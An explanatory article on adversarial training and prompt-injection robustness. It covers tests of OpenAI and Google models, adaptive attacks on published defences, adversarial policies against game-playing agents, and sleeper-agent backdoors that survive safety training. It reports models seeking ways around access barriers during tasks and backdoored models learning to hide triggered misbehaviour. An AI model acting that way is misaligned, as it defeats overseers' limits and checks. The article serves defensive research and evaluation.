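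The rerun of the competition is in one respect the most demanding of the four tests, because GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6. But OpenAI was testing its own model with the attacker it had used in training. GPT-Red was trained against earlier models, and an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might find more attacks that work. However, OpenAI tested the model without the extra safeguards its products include, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often.

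GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks, which are independent of GPT-Red. The grader counted one as a success, but this was an error. However, the contestants wrote the attacks before GPT-5.6 existed, so they could not tailor them to it. Human attacks had also worked in only 13 per cent of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-Red, which left less room for improvement.

The rate of under 4 per cent cannot be compared with the 84 per cent, because OpenAI divides the number of successful attacks by the number of queries to the defender, while the 84 per cent is the share of scenarios in which any attack worked. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives rates for indirect injections of 3.77 per cent for Sol, the flagship of the family, and 3.32 and 2.94 per cent for the cheaper Terra and Luna. For direct injections,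 Sol failed only about 0.05 per cent of the time.

An attacker who can keep trying is much more likely to succeed than one who gets a single attempt. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier test by the security company Gray Swan, in which strong attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100.

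OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities were unaffected and that tests for over-refusal showed no sign of the model refusing legitimate requests by default. The announcement gives no figures for either claim, though the defender's reward favours finishing the task, which makes over-refusal a poor strategy in training.

### Google's training of Gemini

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows why it matters whether the attacker can adapt. It covers attacks that make the model leak private details, such as a passport number, through one of its tools. The attack programs repeatedly revise a piece of text, using language models or random changes, until it works on Gemini. They start a new search for each attack instead of training an attacker's parameters, so they resemble projected gradient descent more than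 GPT-Red.

The team first generated varied conversations and used the attack programs to find injections that worked. Another program then expanded these into many thousands of examples. To get safe answers, the team added a warning to each prompt against revealing private data, and kept only answers that carried out the user's original request. They trained Gemini 2.5 to imitate these answers and also applied reinforcement learning. The training data included email among its tools, but the team reserved the calendar for testing.

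They first replayed injections that had been effective against Gemini 2.0, using 1,799 prompts and five tools that were not in the training data. The attack success rate fell from 92 per cent on Gemini 2.0 to 18 per cent on Gemini 2.5. They then let the attack programs search again with Gemini 2.5 as the target. The table shows how often the best injection found by each program extracted a passport number, first from Gemini 2.0 and then from Gemini 2.5:

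| Attack program | Email | Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Branching search over ordinary wordings | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Rewording guided by a second model | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Random text added to a plain instruction | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Attack success rates fell by about 47 percentage points on average. After training, attacks based on random text almost never worked, even on the calendar, but the best natural-language attack on the calendar still worked nearly every time. Shi and colleagues point out that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had only replayed the old attacks. GPT-5.6's perfect score against human attacks from 2025 may overstate its robustness for the same reason.

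A warning in the prompt reduced the success of that calendar attack more than training did. With the warning, the attack succeeded 10.8 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5. The warning is not a complete solution, because users sometimes want a model to share private details with someone they trust. Training did not noticeably harm Gemini's general performance, and the trained model matched other leading models on a public leaderboard.

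These rates can't show whether Google's method is better or worse than OpenAI's. Google reports the rate for the best injection it found for each setting, while OpenAI averages over all attempts, and the models are about a year apart.

Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of another developer using reinforcement learning against malicious inputs. They say these inputs usually come from human testers, language models prompted to attack, and real attacks on products. None of these is a learned adversary, because none is trained with rewards for making the defender fail.

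### Tests since July 2026

OpenAI continued GPT-Red's approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. In Astra's system card, OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect injections on its own GPT-Red test rose from 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79 per cent for Astra. The failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent.

Gray Swan tested the same two models on 1,810 selected attacks from its 2026 competitions, in coding, computer use and other tool use. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 27.0 per cent of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol and in 8.5 per cent against Astra, about a threefold reduction. The results of the two tests may differ partly because Gray Swan counted success over 15 attempts, a rate that falls slowly if the remaining weaknesses lie in a few scenarios. Astra also had safeguards switched on in Gray Swan's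 test, which may account for some of its lead.

Gray Swan's result is still the better guide to how these models resist unfamiliar attackers, because the attacks did not come from GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 had resisted every human attack from 2025, but in Gray Swan's test a newer selection of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in more than a quarter of cases.

The improvement does not seem to extend equally to every new model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in October. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections, the same as Astra, but failed against 2.87 per cent of indirect ones. If OpenAI used the same test for both models, that failure rate is about 14 times Astra's and not far below GPT-5.6 Sol's.

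Results on jailbreaks are more mixed. GPT-Red had less training on these, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 against attackers that adapt over several messages. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers of this kind that OpenAI had kept out of its training. It also refused most of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of them from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI acknowledges that the comparison with earlier models on that set is uneven, because the attackers wrote the prompts to defeat those models. A similar selection effect may have made GPT-5.1 look unusually weak on the hard class of direct injections.

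A model that resists outsiders' instructions can still overstep its limits on its own initiative. OpenAI tested what its models did when they met a barrier during a task, such as a message denying access. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its outer safeguards. No attacker was involved, so the injections GPT-Red was allowed to make did not cover this kind of failure.

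## Does the robustness hold against a new adversary?

Several of OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 used GPT-Red, whose injections had helped to train the model. A good result against an attacker used in training is weak evidence of robustness, because the defender may have learned to resist little beyond that attacker's usual methods. AdvGame's results illustrate how misleading such a test can be. When Paulus and colleagues tested the finished Qwen defender against the attacker it had trained with, the attacker succeeded 11.3 per cent of the time. This was less than half the worst known failure rate, 25.3 per cent, which came from attacks by the string-searching program GCG.

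### Testing a frozen protagonist

In a sound test, the designer freezes the protagonist after training, then trains new adversaries against it from several starting points and with increasing amounts of computation. The designer reports the protagonist's lowest return against any of these adversaries, along with its return when there is no adversary, since a low return there can show that the policy is overly conservative.

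Several starting points are necessary because a single training run can easily miss a weakness. Suppose each run has a 20 per cent chance of finding it, independently of the others. Five runs will then all miss it 33 per cent of the time, and twenty runs about 1 per cent. But picking the most successful of many adversaries introduces a bias. If 20 adversaries would each win half of their games in the long run, and each plays 100 games, the luckiest will typically win about 59. The designer should therefore choose the most successful adversary on one set of games and measure its win rate on another.

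The test estimates the protagonist's exploitability, which is how far the worst allowed adversary can push its return below the minimax value V:

exploitability(μ) = V − min over ν of J(μ, ν)

In a win-or-lose game where the players swap sides, V is a win rate of 50 per cent. If an adversary wins 91 per cent of its games, exploitability is therefore at least 41 percentage points. The e in the minimax bound is similar, but it is measured from the return against the training adversary instead of from V.

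Calculating exploitability exactly requires searching every possible course of the game, which is infeasible for large games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead use search and reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response. In small games, where they could calculate the exact value, their estimate converged to it. In large games, the method learned to exploit both weak and strong agents, including an AlphaZero agent, a type of program that learns board games by playing against itself. *ApproxED* (2023) uses the same idea during training. It trains networks to learn best responses and trains players to lower the resulting estimate of exploitability.

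As with e, trained adversaries give only a lower bound on exploitability, because they may miss the worst weakness or be misled by masked gradients. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that, against a StarCraft II agent with a frozen policy, an earlier attack method won 31 per cent of games and its new method won 98 per cent. A designer who tested only with the earlier method would have seen no sign of a serious weakness.

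The earlier method failed because it maximised only the adversary's own reward. StarCraft II agents often earn rewards for intermediate achievements, so an adversary can collect them without harming the protagonist. Guo and colleagues instead maximise the difference between the two players' returns, which requires knowing the protagonist's rewards as well.

An adversary trained against a different agent can do more damage than one trained specifically against the protagonist. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), where an adversary removes some of a player's available moves, adversaries transferred from other training runs did slightly more damage than adversaries retrained for each agent. A thorough test should therefore also try attacks that have worked on similar systems.

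### Adversarial policies in simulated sports

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new adversaries against simulated robots that had learned by self-play. The robots had practised against randomly chosen earlier versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. In one game, a humanoid blocker tries to stop a humanoid runner from reaching a finish line. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the runner's training.

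The original blocker stopped the runner in 47 per cent of episodes. The new one never stood up, yet it stopped the runner in 86 per cent. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of the time, so unusual behaviour alone was not enough.

To find out how the new blocker won, the researchers replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a constant, typical starting position. This "masked" runner beat the new blocker 99 per cent of the time but lost to the original blocker 78 per cent of the time. The new blocker evidently won because of what the runner observed, since it hardly obstructed the runner physically.

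Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against the new blocker, and the blocker's win rate fell to about 10 per cent. When they repeated their attack on the retrained runner, they found another blocker that won at least as often as the first had. This one lay on the ground and tripped the runner.

Retraining also harmed ordinary performance. A runner that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the original blocker. A runner that trained against one or the other at random kept more of that ability, but the original blocker's win rate still rose from 48 to 57 per cent.

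In a way, the defence worked. The second adversary had to make physical contact, so retraining may have removed the runner's tendency to fall over when it merely saw an odd posture. Gleave and colleagues suggest continuing to train against a growing pool of adversaries. Results also varied a lot between protagonists that differed only in their random starting point. In a sumo game between humanoids, the attack beat one protagonist about 88 per cent of the time and two others 62 and 45 per cent, so testing one trained policy is a poor guide to how another will perform.

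Later work on more complicated games has also found simple retraining inadequate. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this for StarCraft II agents that faced three adversaries. It describes a more elaborate defence, PATROL, as effective only in zero-sum games with one protagonist and one adversary, and only when the defender already knows the adversary's agent.

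### Go programs that lose to weak players

The simulated robots were poor athletes by human standards, so a better protagonist might have fewer weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go and far stronger than any human. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. The adversary won 97 per cent of games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat the adversary.

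Go players take turns placing stones, and they capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. In the adversary's main strategy, the cyclic attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and the adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not recognise the danger until it is too late to save the ring. A human in KataGo's position can easily escape by capturing the small group first.

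Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had introduced in December 2022, was to start some of the program's self-play games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. These made up 0.08 per cent of games at first and later a few tenths of a per cent.

Tseng and colleagues designed the other two. In one, they alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary for nine rounds. KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer to test whether the network's design caused its vulnerability. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, whereas a vision transformer can relate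 distant parts of the board directly.

The table gives the results of new attacks. "Visits" measure how much the program searches before each move, and 64 are enough for KataGo to play better than humans. The last column compares the computation used to train each side, including the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from.

| Protagonist | Adversary | Visits | Adversary wins | Adversary's compute as share of protagonist's |
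|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
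| After nine rounds | Fresh, early start | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh, late start | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The figure for the transformer looks odd because Tseng and colleagues trained that network for only 563 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor). Most of the adversary's compute went into its original training against KataGo. Adapting it to the transformer took about 409 GPU-days, 73 per cent of the transformer's own training. The attack's success against a transformer rules out convolution as the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because training only against opponents that play the same way may never correct a program's errors in judging rings.

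Each defence worked well against attacks that the program had already encountered. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions to its training data from the two adversaries that had beaten the December version. One used a cyclic attack. The other used a gift attack, which leads KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition prevents it from recapturing. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary's from 91 per cent to zero at 512 visits. But the researchers then trained another cyclic adversary, which used a larger ring and beat the May version in 75 per cent of games.

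Nine rounds of training produced a similar pattern. With enough search, the final program usually beat all eight adversaries it had trained against, but at 4,096 visits it lost most of its games to the ninth, which it had not trained against. All nine used a cyclic attack, varying the size and shape of the group inside the ring. A person who knew how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat them all, so the program had learned something much narrower than the general principle. It had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66 per cent of its games against the original network when both used 4,096 visits.

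To check the result, Tseng and colleagues trained two new adversaries that had not played any of the intermediate programs. One started from an early version of the original adversary, before it had learned the cyclic attack, and the other from the finished version. Both did well at 512 visits but won only 4 and 5 per cent of games at 4,096. The ninth adversary won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, so these two tests alone would have made the program seem almost secure at that level of search.

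Both fresh adversaries had stopped improving, but this is poor evidence that no better attack exists. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search. Progress also depended on the starting point, as the win rate of an adversary started from KataGo's own network stayed flat for 50 million training steps.

### Adaptive attacks on published defences

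Language-model defences have often done badly against attackers who know how they work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For each one, they chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed, adapted it to the defence and ran it with a lot of computation. The automated attacks used reinforcement learning, evolutionary search or gradients, and more than 500 people took part in a separate attack competition. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand because automatic judges can be fooled.

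The attack success rate was above 90 per cent for most of the defences. Most of the original papers had reported rates near zero, typically after testing against a fixed set of old attacks or running general-purpose attack programs with little computation.

Three of the defences trained a model on examples of attacks. Meta SecAlign, which protects models that use tools, failed against 2 per cent of a fixed set of attacks and 96 per cent of adaptive ones. Circuit Breakers failed against every jailbreak request in HarmBench, and StruQ failed in every case tested. Their training examples came from written rules and optimisation programs, and none of the three co-trained with a learned adversary.

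A fourth defence, Data Sentinel, is closer to the minimax game. It places a detector in front of the model and trains the detector with a minimax objective to catch injections designed to evade it. But Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker that made the protected model carry out a different task from the one assigned with over 80 per cent accuracy, about the same as for an undefended model.

These results don't show that co-training fails for language models, because the 12 defences did not include AdvGame, Self-RedTeam or AdvGRPO. Nasr and colleagues argue that adversarial training produces meaningful robustness only when the attacks are optimised during training, and then only against the kinds of attack used. Their evidence comes from image classifiers. Paulus and colleagues did run adaptive attacks on AdvGame's defenders, but mostly with existing programs not tailored to the defence,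 a practice that Nasr and colleagues criticise.

Even the adaptive programs missed attacks that people found. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people could attempt each scenario. Still, a designer who relied on the search alone would have wrongly judged almost a third of the cases safe. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most fail to prove that a defence is broken.

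### Hidden triggers

Some weaknesses, such as backdoors with hidden triggers, are almost impossible to find by trial and error. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave helpfully until they saw a trigger, such as a certain year in their instructions, and then to misbehave. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this behaviour could survive supervised training, training on human preferences and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they hid the behaviour more effectively.

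For example, suppose a model is meant to misbehave only when the year is 2024, but sometimes also misbehaves when a prompt hints at a later date. An attacker that does not know the trigger will find some of these hints, and training will teach the model to behave well on them. The exact trigger never comes up, so training does not discourage the model from misbehaving on it. The attack success rate falls to zero while the model becomes more precise about when to misbehave.

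Even a short trigger can be hard to guess. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters, so an attacker that tries a million of them has roughly a 1 in 209,000 chance of including the right one. Every wrong guess receives the same reward, so a learned attacker can't tell whether it is getting closer. Partial reactions to near misses would help it, but adversarial training tends to remove them. This makes the model harder to test but no safer against whoever planted the trigger.

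Researchers have since tried to find triggers by examining models' internal activity. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares tools for doing this on sleeper agents. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a related method on an openly available reconstruction of one of the models from *Sleeper Agents*. This reconstruction repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment".

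The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the behaviour. For a model that stops refusing when a request is placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an old-fashioned character, again without triggering the jailbreak. An attacker could use clues like these to decide where to start searching. If the attacker found the real trigger, adversarial training could then include it, but these two examples do not show whether that would happen.

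### Does each round move the weakness or raise the cost?

Adversarial training could still be worthwhile if the weaknesses it leaves take a lot of computation to find. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring this as the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. Experiments can only give an upper bound on this minimum, since someone may always find an attack that needs less computation. For a win rate of 50 per cent, the minimum is at most the computation needed to train the protagonist, because a copy of the protagonist wins half of its games against the original.

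If training makes the system harder to attack, each new attack should need more computation than the last to reach the same win rate against the same amount of search. The computation needed should stay about level if each round of training only replaces one weakness with another.

*Position* (2025), a paper on mathematically certified defences, describes the history of image classification as a cycle in which new attacks defeat each defence and prompt another. That fits the idea that the weakness moves, but we can't tell from a list of broken defences how much effort each attack took. The simulated runner provides more direct evidence, though only for one round of retraining. Gleave and colleagues' method worked at least as well on the retrained runner as on the original.

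In contrast, *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) found that new adversaries needed more time steps to start succeeding when the protagonist had trained against a varied population of opponents. Gleave's protagonists had trained against earlier versions of a single opponent, so the variety of opponents may matter more than the number of training rounds.

KataGo's public versions provide a longer series. Adapting the original cyclic adversary to the May 2023 version took about 1,155 GPU-days. Adapting the resulting adversary took 1,098 GPU-days for the December version and only 293 for the May 2024 version. The last adversary also had the highest win rate of the three at 4,096 visits, so there was no sign that extra defensive training made the next attack need more compute. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers changed their training settings and think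 an overly gradual curriculum slowed the attack on the December version. The defence did make the attacks less successful, since none of the three adversaries matched the 97 per cent win rate against the undefended program.

The nine-round experiment points the other way. The table shows the GPU-days spent on each side, and the most search that the adversary had to overcome during training:

| Round | Training KataGo | Training the adversary | Most visits reached |
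|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The first adversary reached 1,024 visits after 238 GPU-days, while the ninth used four times as much computation and reached half as many visits. This suggests that later adversaries needed more computation, but the trend is unreliable. Tseng and colleagues had no consistent rule for when to stop, and they used 420 GPU-days of the fourth round on a practice stage that later proved unnecessary. From that round on, they also used a setting that probably made KataGo play more strongly during the adversary's training, so later adversaries may have had a harder task for reasons unrelated to the defence.

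Results from the fresh adversaries suggest that the defended program took more compute to beat than the undefended one only when it could search deeply. One fresh adversary was winning over 60 per cent of games against it at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, less than the original adversary had needed to do the same against the undefended program. At 4,096 visits, the fresh adversary was still losing 96 per cent of its games after 1,401 GPU-days. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days in total to win 97 per cent of games against the undefended program at the same number of visits.

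We can learn even less about the cost of attacks from the evidence on language models. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computation because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They also argue that a defence is not really secure if a cluster of processors can overcome it in a day. That standard makes sense for a secret worth millions, but an attack that costs 1,000 dollars is not worth developing for a prompt injection that could steal 50 dollars, unless the attacker can use it many times.

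Attackers can often reuse an attack. A human expert learned to carry out several of the Go attacks by hand, without using any compute, and a working jailbreak can spread to thousands of users within hours. How much a system benefits from attacks being hard to find therefore depends on how quickly its developer can respond. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to resist the latest adversary took 282 GPU-days, while finding the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. A developer who notices a new attack and retrains promptly can take advantage of that difference, but a model that is never updated after release stays vulnerable to every attack found later.
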